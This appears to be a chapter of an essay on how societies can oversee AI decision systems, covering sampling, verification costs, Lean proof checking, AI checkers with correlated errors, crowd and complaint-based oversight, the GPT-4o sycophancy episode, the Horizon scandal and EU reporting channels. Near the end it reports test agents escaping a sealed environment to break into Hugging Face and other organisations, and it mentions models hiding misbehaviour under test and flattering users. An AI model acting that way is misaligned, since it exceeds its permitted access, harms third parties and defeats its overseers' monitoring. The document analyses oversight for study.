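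Rare disasters are much harder to find. A one-in-a-million failure happens ten times a day in this country, which is a catastrophe if the failure is a fatal dosing error. An overseer has to check about 3 million cases to be 95% sure of seeing one. If the failure is specific to a single use, those 3 million cases are everything that use produces in 300 days. No plausible number of reviewers, expert or amateur, can rule out such failures by reading random outputs.

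An overseer who knows where to look needs to check far fewer cases. Say a system wrongly refuses 10% of claimants with a particular illness, and they make up 2% of all claimants. The fault affects 0.2% of cases, so finding it by random sampling takes about 1,500 cases, whereas 29 are enough if the overseer samples only people with that illness. In Arkansas, the people to sample would have been those with diabetes or cerebral palsy. Somebody first has to suspect that the system is wrongly refusing that group, and the suspicion may come from a nurse, a lawyer or a run of complaints rather than from a statistician.

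A sample also describes the system only as it was on the day the sample was taken. If the provider releases four new models a year, the 30 person-years become 120. A system may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, and Chan and colleagues point out that when a system hides misbehaviour, it is hard to tell whether safety is improving.

The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every fault. If they catch only a share d of the faulty drafts they read, the chance that a given case reveals a failure drops from p to pd, and the sample has to grow to about 3/(pd). *One note in three* (2026), a census of errors in notes written by AI medical scribes, cites a vendor's preprint in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If everything the automated reviewer flagged was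 a real error, the clinicians caught about a quarter of the faulty notes, and a sample of 299 would have to grow to about 1,200. Some of the flags may have been wrong, in which case the clinicians caught a larger share.

A larger sample compensates for reviewers who miss faults at random. It doesn't help with a kind of fault they never recognise, because their chance of detecting it is zero however many cases they check. More reviewers with the same training would not find it either.

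### When checking costs more than anyone will pay

Ten minutes a case is realistic for some work and absurd for other work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model around this difference. In the model, each task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, and firms automate a task once that cost drops below the wage of the person who would do it. The cost to verify is

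c_H = w × t / S,

where w is the checker's wage, S is the checker's accumulated experience, and t is the time it takes for the truth about an outcome to emerge. Firms pay for checking only if c_H is below their verification budget, meaning the most they will spend to make sure that the task went right.

The formula's result depends mostly on the waiting time t, which ranges from milliseconds for a programming error that a compiler catches to years for a venture capital investment. Catalini and colleagues count the wait as part of the burden of checking, even when the reading takes minutes, because whoever approves the work is answerable for it until the result is known. On this view, a bank employee can easily check whether an AI-drafted loan approval follows the bank's rules, but it is hard to vouch that the borrower can afford the loan.

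The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do cost-effectively minus the share that people can afford to verify. If, out of 100 tasks, 70 are cheap to automate, 50 are affordable to verify, and 40 are both, the gap is 20 percentage points. But 30 tasks are cheap to automate and too expensive to verify. Those 30 are the dangerous ones, because firms have a reason to automate them anyway. The gap is therefore only a rough gauge of the danger. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that it can even be negative, when people can verify many tasks that AI cannot yet do cheaply.

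They expect the gap to widen. Computing power can keep growing, while experience builds up slowly through practice and shrinks if AI takes the junior work through which people gain it (the "missing junior loop"). More experienced checkers may not help, because their pay can rise faster than their speed. If pay is proportional to experience raised to the power of 1.5, a checker with four times the experience works four times as fast but earns eight times as much, so each check costs twice as much.

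Expert checking will therefore be rationed. Catalini and colleagues predict that firms will hire expert verifiers where mistakes are expensive for the firm itself, as in healthcare, finance and defence, but not where the harm is spread across many people or appears late. Even firms that hire experts will have them check only samples. A company that bears only part of the harm it causes will also spend too little on verification, so Catalini and colleagues favor strict liability and compulsory insurance. In the benefits agency described earlier, where managers rewarded speed, making the agency pay for wrongful refusals would do more to improve checking than another training course.

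In the model, alignment, the match between what AI systems do and what people intend, also needs upkeep. It decays exponentially when the gap is positive and there is no continuing oversight. This decay is an assumption in the equations, not a measured rate, but it fits the point that one round of sampling does not last.

Catalini and colleagues have no data on how many tasks fall into each group, so their model explains why rationing would happen but not how severe it will be. They also worry that people will verify a smaller proportion of AI work as the volume grows. For faults that recur across many decisions, the number of decisions checked matters more than the proportion. Reading 299 drafts out of 10 million, or 0.003%, provides the same assurance about a fault that affects 1% of drafts as reading 299 out of 30,000. The falling proportion does matter for rare failures and for the individual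 claimants whose drafts nobody read.

### The proof that computers checked in a day

Another assumption of the model is that verification depends on scarce human time. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. The proof was 17 million lines long. A person who spent ten seconds on each line would need about 29 working years to read it once.

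Nobody had to check the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by hand, because it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. It builds on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct the next day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs the individual checks. One independent checking program took just under 28 minutes on a large computer, and another took 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

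Writing mathematics in a form that machines can check used to be slow. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres took about 20 years of human work and was about 500,000 lines long. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had generated a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. AI thus increased the amount of work to check, but produced it in a form that lets machines do the checking.

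People still had to judge whether the theorem the computer checked was the one mathematicians care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, shows how easily a formal statement goes wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The obvious two-line translation into Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The computer accepts the statement, although it would reject any attempt to prove it. A more dangerous mistake is to write a statement that is provable but weaker than people think.

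Such mismatches are common. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of those does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper had Lean code could easily assume so.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the risk of a wrong formal statement was unusually low. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have tailored the statement to fit the proof. The statement is a single short definition, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it and the concepts it uses. Two separate programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement. Other theorems need much more reading. The classification of finite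 simple groups, which an AI system has also proved formally, rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post says its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked a crucial part of them.

People also had to decide which checking programs to trust. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, including bugs in Lean's core checker and its alternatives. Some users feared that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner had not seen one do so unless asked. Lean's developers recommend running several checkers written by different people, on the grounds that a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Breitner had just built a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

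Some results needed interpreting. Older versions of two checkers could not process the Riemann proof, and someone had to establish that the cause was a missing feature rather than an error in the proof. Another checker hit its time limit on five of the 175,187 modules and passed them once Sutherland raised the limit.

Catalini and colleagues have an answer to this example. They list mathematical proof among the areas where checking is easy, and their model counts a check that a machine can perform, such as a software test, as execution rather than verification. That makes verification depend on human time partly by definition, so the practical question is how much checking is left for people once machines have done what they can. For the Riemann hypothesis, people still had to check one short statement, the definitions it relies on and a few decisions about software. A few dozen specialists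 could do that, and everyone else could rely on them.

Most of the country's 10 million decisions cannot be checked this way. A computer can confirm that an applicant's income is below a threshold, but no formal statement captures whether a disabled person needs six hours of care a day or eight. Even if ordinary software could settle 90% of the drafts, people would still have to check a million a day, which would take about 21,000 reviewers. Formal checking also cannot catch errors in the rule. If a formula for care hours mishandles cerebral palsy, as the one in Arkansas did, a program that compares each decision with the formula will pass every decision that follows it.

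### AI that checks AI

When no formal rule can settle a decision, the obvious way to check more without hiring more people is to have another AI model do the reading. Suppose an AI checker read all 10 million drafts and flagged 2% of them for human review. The human review would then take about 4,200 reviewers instead of 208,000. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems leave extensive logs of their work, and that AI agents can be monitored continuously, which human staff would not accept.

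This depends on the checker flagging the right 2%. Researchers usually test that by planting errors and counting how many the checker finds. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and models from other companies reviewed Opus 4.6's work and together found 56.7% of the planted errors. At that rate, a system with faults in 1% of its drafts would still have them in 0.43% after review, even if people corrected every fault the checkers found. Newer models have since replaced these and would probably find more.

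The results are similar for scientific papers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that a model with a simple prompt found 45.8% of small errors planted in the mathematics, and a more elaborate reviewing system found 47.3%. The elaborate system found 10 to 18 percentage points more of the errors in claims, reasoning and experiments. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) concludes that current models can usefully suggest comments to human reviewers but should not score papers, screen them or check their figures. That study tested only two models, on manuscripts from a single venue.

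Checking a benefit refusal also takes knowledge of the law, which a model may lack. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access. The best answered 90.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but on free-text answers no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. Only about half of the legal rules the models cited were right, and the rest were the wrong rules or did not exist. Manrique and colleagues think letting models draw on authoritative sources is a promising remedy, so an agency should at least give its checker the text of the rules.

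An AI checker can be better than a tired person without being perfect. In the preprint on medical notes, the automated reviewer flagged errors in four times as many notes as the clinicians did. The census that cites it also used AI models to find errors. People checked samples of those findings and upheld 20 of 21 in one sample and all 12 in another, although a physician who co-wrote the census did much of the checking. The findings were therefore mostly real, but the samples can't show how many errors the models missed.

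People and AI also seem to notice different things. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, human and AI reviewers mostly commented on different paragraphs of the same papers. If both sets of comments are sound, human and AI reviewers together will catch more than either would alone. That is a reason to keep human reviewers even when the AI is better on average.

The more serious problem is that an AI checker may make the same mistakes as the AI it checks. Suppose 1% of drafts are faulty and the checker catches 90% of faults. If its misses are unrelated to how the faults arose, 0.1% of drafts are faulty and unflagged. Now suppose half the faults come from a misreading of the law that both models share, and the checker catches none of those and 90% of the rest. Then 0.55% of drafts are faulty and unflagged, more than five times as many, and the checker's own reports would not reveal the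 difference.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much AI models' errors overlap. Nine models from seven model families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their majority verdict with that of 100 people. The models' majority was right 72% of the time, almost exactly the score of the best single model. It would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had erred independently. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

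The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli found a φ of 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 votes. Adding judges barely helps, because the formula never rises above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Some of these items are ambiguous enough that people disagree about them too, so the figures may not carry over to questions with definite answers.

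More capable models may not fix the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree with each other when both were wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after controlling for accuracy. Buying the checker from a different company is therefore sensible but does not guarantee an independent check.

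In Catalini and colleagues' model, shared errors create false confidence. AI checking looks cheap, so more tasks count as verified while the systems drift further from what people want. The model includes a large penalty for this. Catalini and colleagues chose its size themselves, but Kohli's measurements support the concern behind the penalty.

This problem is less serious for Lean's checkers. Sutherland used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to run the checks on the Riemann proof, but the verdicts came from fixed programs that anyone with a big enough computer could run again. An AI model's opinion on a refusal letter can't be confirmed this way, so somebody has to find out how good the opinion is.

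People can apply the sampling rule to the AI checker by examining a random sample of the drafts it passed. If 1% or more of those drafts are faulty, a sample of 299 gives at least a 95% chance of seeing a faulty one. Doing this for all 1,000 uses would again take about 30 person-years, a small amount of work given that it allows AI checkers to be used on the other drafts. But the reviewers must not see the AI's verdict first, or they may agree with it. They must also be able to find the faults without its help, so each use needs at least a few people who still have that skill.

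## What users and affected people can detect

Those reviewers are paid and know the rules for one particular use of AI. Far more people read AI output every day without being paid to, because they use an AI system or are affected by its decisions. If they could reliably tell good output from bad, a society would have much more oversight capacity than it pays for.

### Majorities and shared mistakes

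The classic argument for trusting many ordinary judges is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number n of people vote on a question with two possible answers, each of them is right with probability p, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

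where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right. If p is above one half, P climbs towards certainty as the group grows. If p is below one half, P falls towards zero.

A majority of 101 people who are each right 60% of the time is right about 98% of the time. If each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, so asking one of them at random would be better. Whether a crowd is useful as an overseer can therefore depend on a few percentage points of individual accuracy.

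It also depends on people making different mistakes, which is less likely when they all use the same chatbot. Suppose the chatbot is right about 80% of such questions, and 40 of the 101 people repeat its answer while the other 61 judge for themselves. The average person is then right 68% of the time instead of 60%. But when the chatbot is wrong, at least 51 of the 61 independent judges have to be right for the majority to be right, which almost never happens. The majority's accuracy therefore drops from 98% to 80%, the same as the chatbot's. If only 20 people copy the chatbot, the majority is right about 87% of the time.

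People also share errors without AI, since they read the same newspapers and went to similar schools. If the average correlation between people's errors is 0.1, then 101 people are equivalent to about nine independent judges, by the formula that Kohli applied to AI judges. When nine independent people are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 73% of the time.

A more basic limit on applying the theorem to AI supervision is that many people have to judge the same thing. In the imagined country, each of the 10 million daily drafts concerns a different person, so there is usually no group to judge any one draft. A crowd could judge what a model tells everyone about vaccines, but not whether the model got one claimant's income right.

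### Experiments with untrained judges

Real crowds can judge public claims well. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues asked 1,128 Americans to rate 20 articles each from a set of 207 that Facebook's algorithm had flagged for fact-checking. The participants read only the headline and opening sentence, while three professional fact-checkers researched the full articles. The average rating of a small crowd with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

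The fact-checkers did not agree very closely (their ratings correlated at 0.62 on average), so the crowd matched an imperfect standard. Still, its members had no training and spent very little time on each article. The result also depended on the researchers, who balanced the crowd politically, collected the answers separately and averaged them. People who argue about an article on social media don't meet those conditions, since they see each other's opinions.

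Some people have also become very good at recognising AI-written text, apparently just by using AI a lot. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to judge short English non-fiction articles. Each batch contained 30 articles by people and 30 by an AI model, paired by title. The four freelancers who rarely used AI, or never used it for writing, caught 56.7% of the AI articles but wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, which is little better than chance. The five who often used AI for writing caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged only 3% or 4%. Their majority vote misjudged one of the 300 articles across five batches.

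Nobody trained the five or told them which answers were wrong. The researchers noticed that one heavy user did almost perfectly, then looked for four more people with similar backgrounds, and all four did well too. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, although people who write and edit for a living may also be unusually close readers.

The skill was less reliable than one would expect from the average. One of the five caught at least 26 of the 30 AI articles in each of the first three batches. Against o1-pro, a newer model, the same person caught only five of 30, and then none after the researchers told the model to write more like a human. Another, who had never used Claude, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the batch that contained Claude's writing. The majority vote stayed accurate because the others did not make the same mistakes, as Condorcet's theorem requires. All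 the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the five relied heavily on words those models overused, so their knowledge may be out of date.

Recognising AI writing is also a different skill from judging whether it is true, and people seem to be much worse at judging truth. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people AI answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the answers' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

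Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to everyday use in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do. The AI models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the descriptions directly. People who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. The rate was low partly because people left out important details. But the models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations, so many people saw a right answer among wrong ones and failed to pick it.

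Newer models make fewer mistakes than the ones in these experiments. That helps people who ask a chatbot about a rash, but it does not make them better at noticing the mistakes that remain.

Training can help with narrow detection tasks. In a 2025 experiment by Gray and colleagues, people who had five minutes of training on the typical flaws of AI-generated faces recognised 51% of them, while untrained people recognised 31%. There is little comparable evidence that training helps people check the content of AI answers, and bad advice still misled the 44 physicians after their 20-hour course. Ordinary use seems to teach people what AI output looks like, but judging whether a particular answer is right requires knowledge of the subject, which people mostly learn elsewhere.

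### Everyday auditing

Users can do more than judge one output at a time. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) coined the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for cases in which users detect, understand and question a system's harmful behaviour while using it. Somebody notices something odd and tells others, they propose and test explanations, and in the best case the company fixes the problem. This is looser than an audit in the sense used so far, because there are no fixed standards and nobody has appointed the auditors.

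In 2020, for example, a Twitter user noticed that the algorithm that cropped the site's image previews kept showing a white man's face and cutting out his Black colleague's. Other users then posted tall pictures with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other. They swapped the faces' positions and the colours of the men's ties to test whether something other than race could explain the choice.

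Those tests got Twitter's attention, but they could not show how large the bias was because people were more likely to share striking results. The company's researchers later confirmed the bias in a larger test on paired photographs, which found a 4% difference from equal treatment in favour of white people and 8% in favour of women. Twitter then largely stopped cropping pictures automatically.

None of this took much technical skill, because anyone could post two pictures and see the result within seconds. But a benefit claimant can't resubmit her claim with a different diagnosis to see whether the answer changes, and she rarely sees anybody else's letter. Everyday auditing works best on public systems that people can try repeatedly for free and whose failures are easy to see.

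### Police patrols and fire alarms

In a 1984 article on how the US Congress oversees government agencies, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished "police patrols" from "fire alarms". On a patrol, the overseer looks for violations itself, for example by examining a sample of an agency's decisions. With fire alarms, the overseer sets up procedures for other people to report violations and waits for their reports. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress relied on alarms, which require less effort from it, and that scholars were wrong to accuse it of neglecting oversight because it did little patrolling. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, add that the prospect of an alarm may deter officials from misbehaving.

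Patrols need people who can recognise a fault unprompted, such as the expert reviewers who read random samples. Someone who raises a fire alarm only needs to know their own situation and notice that something looks wrong. Whoever receives the alarm then has to work out whether it is justified, which usually takes an expert. Fire alarms therefore reduce the number of experts a society needs, but some are still necessary.

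Checking complaints can take far less time than reading drafts at random. In one of the country's 1,000 uses, 100 of the 10,000 daily drafts are faulty. Suppose half the people who receive a faulty draft complain, and so do 2% of everyone else. The organisation gets 248 complaints, of which 50 are justified. Checking them all at ten minutes each takes about 41 hours. To find 50 faulty drafts by reading at random, staff would have to read about 5,000 drafts, which would take more than 800 hours.

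Now suppose that only 1% of the people with faulty drafts complain, perhaps because the appeals process is confusing or they fear losing what they already get. The organisation receives 199 complaints, of which one is justified. Reading them finds faults half as often as reading drafts at random would. Complaints are worth reading first only if people who received a wrong decision are more likely to complain than people who received a correct one.

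People also complain selectively. Cameron and Gordon describe Canice Prendergast's work on service agencies, whose clients complain when the agency refuses them something but not when it grants them something by mistake. They compare these clients to students, who contest grades that are too low but keep quiet about grades that are too high. An AI system could wrongly approve loans or benefits for years without any complaints from the recipients. An agency that judges its software by the number of complaints would have a reason to prefer software that approves too much.

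Too many alarms can be as useless as too few. Cameron and Gordon also cite research on American appeals courts, where a judge who disagrees with colleagues can alert the Supreme Court by dissenting. A judge who dissents over every minor point risks being ignored when the issue is serious. In their own model of elections, a challenger's warnings about an incumbent can be very informative, but only if voters can check them with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can call them fake and voters may ignore them. Software faults differ from political scandals, but complaints about either are easy to dismiss when people can't check the evidence.

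Some harms prompt no complaints from the people they affect. A person who never sees a job advert because an algorithm showed it to somebody else does not know there is anything to complain about. Others get a slightly worse price or a slightly later appointment. These losses are too small for anyone to pursue, though they may add up to a lot across a country. Harm that looks like ordinary bad luck is also hard to spot, as with the heart attacks that Vioxx caused. Sometimes people do not complain because they like what is harming them.

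### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. The model praised absurd business ideas and, in one widely shared exchange, congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The company then explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

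Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no test that measured it. The results of its other tests were good, and the small share of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model based on these results, and later called that the wrong decision.

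Users contributed to the problem and also exposed it. The update had given more weight to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people leave on answers, and OpenAI thought this had weakened the part of the training that limited flattery. People tend to reward answers that praise them. Flattered users may well judge an answer's quality correctly less than half the time, and if so, Condorcet's theorem implies that more ratings make the overall verdict worse. The users who caught the problem posted whole conversations and explained what was wrong with them. Within days of the release, anyone with a ChatGPT account could try to reproduce what they had found.

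Some testers noticed signs of the problem before the public complained, when stopping the release would have prevented it, so this case doesn't show that the public did better than the experts. The testers had no measurement to weigh against the other measurements, and they lacked the authority to stop the release without one. The public had neither, but journalists and competitors could see its complaints, and OpenAI could not easily ignore them.

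### The Horizon scandal

British sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run local post office branches, also noticed that a computer system was wrong, but it took them about 20 years to prove it. From 1999 the Post Office made them use Horizon, an accounting system built by the Japanese company Fujitsu. Horizon was conventional software, not AI, but its users could not inspect its results, and the Post Office trusted those results more than it trusted the users.

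Horizon had bugs that made branches appear to be short of money. Sub-postmasters knew what was in their tills, and many reported the discrepancy. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, called the Post Office's helplines 91 times. The Post Office told some callers that nobody else was having problems. It held sub-postmasters liable for the apparent shortfalls under their contracts and prosecuted hundreds of them. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, including some brought by other authorities.

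Better skills would probably not have helped these sub-postmasters, who could do the accounts and in some cases correctly suspected the software. The records that could have proved it belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu, whose staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. The courts made this worse because, for most of the period, English law presumed that a computer had worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it had not, and a sub-postmaster had no way to get that evidence.

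The reports also went to an organisation with a strong interest in disbelieving them, since the Post Office ran the helpline, demanded the missing money and brought many of the prosecutions. One caller with an unexplained shortfall looks like a thief or a poor bookkeeper, so a software fault becomes apparent only when someone counts several hundred such callers and is willing to conclude that the software is to blame.

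The sub-postmasters eventually did the counting themselves. The magazine Computer Weekly published seven of their stories in 2009, and the campaigner Alan Bates and others formed a group that year. Later, 555 sub-postmasters sued together, which gave them the money and legal standing to have experts examine Horizon's records. In December 2019 a High Court judge ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

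Ordinary people noticed a fault in both cases. Anyone could reproduce GPT-4o's flattery, but a sub-postmaster could not re-run transactions on Fujitsu's computers. As with Horizon, people affected by most AI decisions about individuals cannot re-run them. A claimant who is refused may be sure the decision is wrong but have no way to show that the model, rather than her paperwork, caused the error.

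### Where Europeans can report a fault

Because alarms depend so much on who receives them, the design of a reporting system matters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven design choices, including who submits and receives reports, whether people can report anonymously, and what happens afterwards. The European Union has recently made these choices for the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office, which has three reporting channels, began enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks) on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

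| Channel | Who can use it | What they can report | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | Breaches involving AI systems that the AI Office supervises, except breaches of the duties of model providers | No |
| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build a product on another company's general-purpose model | Breaches of the duties of model providers | No |
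| Whistleblower Tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Possible violations of the Act | Yes |

The public sees the least of the labs. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of companies that make general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), these duties include reporting serious incidents, keeping models secure and, for the most advanced models, assessing large-scale risks. Someone who suspects a lab of concealing a serious incident therefore can't report it through the public form.

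The tool does not cover most decisions about individuals either. The AI Office supervises AI systems whose maker also made the underlying model, and AI inside very large online platforms and search engines, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Complaints about other systems go to national authorities. A claimant whose local benefits agency uses a system from a small software company would normally have to find the right national body. That body cannot yet enforce the Act's main duties for such systems, because the EU has postponed those duties. A ChatGPT user who objected to flattery could use the tool, since OpenAI makes both the model and the product. But the user would have to describe a breach of the Act, and excessive praise is not obviously one.

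There is a reasonable case for leaving complaints about model providers to people who are better informed than the general public. Few members of the public could judge whether a lab's risk assessment was adequate, and thousands of vague complaints would burden the people who read them. Companies that build on a model see much more of how it behaves, and they have technical staff who can document a fault.

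If these companies are unhappy with a model, they may also find it safer to switch to another than to complain. PPC Land points out that a company using the downstream channel has to name itself in a complaint about a supplier it depends on. The Commission keeps personal data from the complaint for ten years after closing the file, and the supplier can access the file to defend itself.

Employees of the labs know the most, and they also risk the most by reporting problems. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets them report securely and answer follow-up questions anonymously through an encrypted inbox. The tool opened in November 2025, months before the AI Office could enforce the rules. However, the EU's whistleblower law protects people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act only from 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up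 whistleblower tool for AI Act*. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says that whistleblowers should hear what the office has done about their report within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

### How the Hugging Face intrusion became known

The month before enforcement started, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to attack practice targets in a sealed environment, but they got onto the internet and looked for the answers to their test.

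According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages through an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. When the agents' activity caused an outage in July, the leaders who handled it did not know about the message board or realise how much it mattered. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 11 July agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

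Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help from OpenAI, as KQED reported, and disclosed it on 16 July. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that Hugging Face already knew then that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July. OpenAI connected this activity to the intrusion the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

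So Hugging Face, the affected party, noticed the harm before the company responsible did, which is how a fire alarm should work. But Hugging Face is a technology company whose staff know how to trace an intrusion, and not every victim has such staff. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. According to Silicon Canals, the earliest case dated from April, and two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them in late July. Anthropic found the break-ins by patrolling its own records, and the law firm Faegre Drinker reports that it went through more than 141,000 of them.

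Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion involving OpenAI from "a corporate blog post", according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. But a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before their incidents became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*.

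The two accounts may be compatible, since the Commission could have known before members of Parliament did. Benifei's broader complaint holds either way, because in both accounts Brussels found out who was responsible when the company chose to tell it. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, similarly says that almost everything outsiders know about the incident comes from OpenAI.

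It is unclear whether OpenAI had to tell anyone. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires that a model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is hard to know whether that happened without the facts a report is supposed to contain.

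In Europe, companies must report serious incidents without undue delay, but lawyers disagree about whether that duty covered the Hugging Face case. CEP's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* points to the Act's exemption for testing before a product reaches the market. But one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, according to the DIGITAL SME Alliance. OpenAI's reporting record since then is mixed. The Commission said in September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about agents that took over a German website in May, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). But it confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

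The AI Office has since judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered to be insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that investigations could begin as early as December.

UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) quotes a business scholar, Laseter, who warns that stricter reporting rules, if badly designed, may discourage voluntary reports and leave governments knowing less. Arnold and Llerena, by contrast, see a danger in voluntary reporting, because companies that come forward attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. They suggest compulsory but confidential reports, filed periodically for less urgent incidents,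 which would address much of Laseter's concern.

Even a strict duty to report covers only what a company knows. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July, so even under such a duty, Brussels could hardly have learned of the connection much sooner than it did from the blog post. The staff who saw agents reaching the internet in late May could have raised the alarm earlier. The whistleblower tool was already open, but its users did not yet have full legal protection, and the staff may not have realised that what they had seen was worth reporting.

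## Independent auditors

An auditor inspects a company without waiting for a complaint or the company's own report, then publishes a conclusion for people who could not have inspected it themselves. Investors have relied on audits of company accounts for about a century, and people who want AI companies audited usually take these audits as their model.

### How the audit of company accounts works

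Suppose a company reports a profit of $2 billion. A pensioner who owns some of its shares can't check the figure, because the records are private and she wouldn't know how to read them. An auditor checks it for her. Accounting standards already define what counts as profit, and the auditor can see contracts, invoices and bank statements, and ask the bank directly whether the money is there. The auditor then publishes a signed opinion on whether the accounts give a fair picture, and investors can sue if the work was careless. The pensioner only needs to know whether the opinion was favourable, and a million other shareholders can rely on it too.

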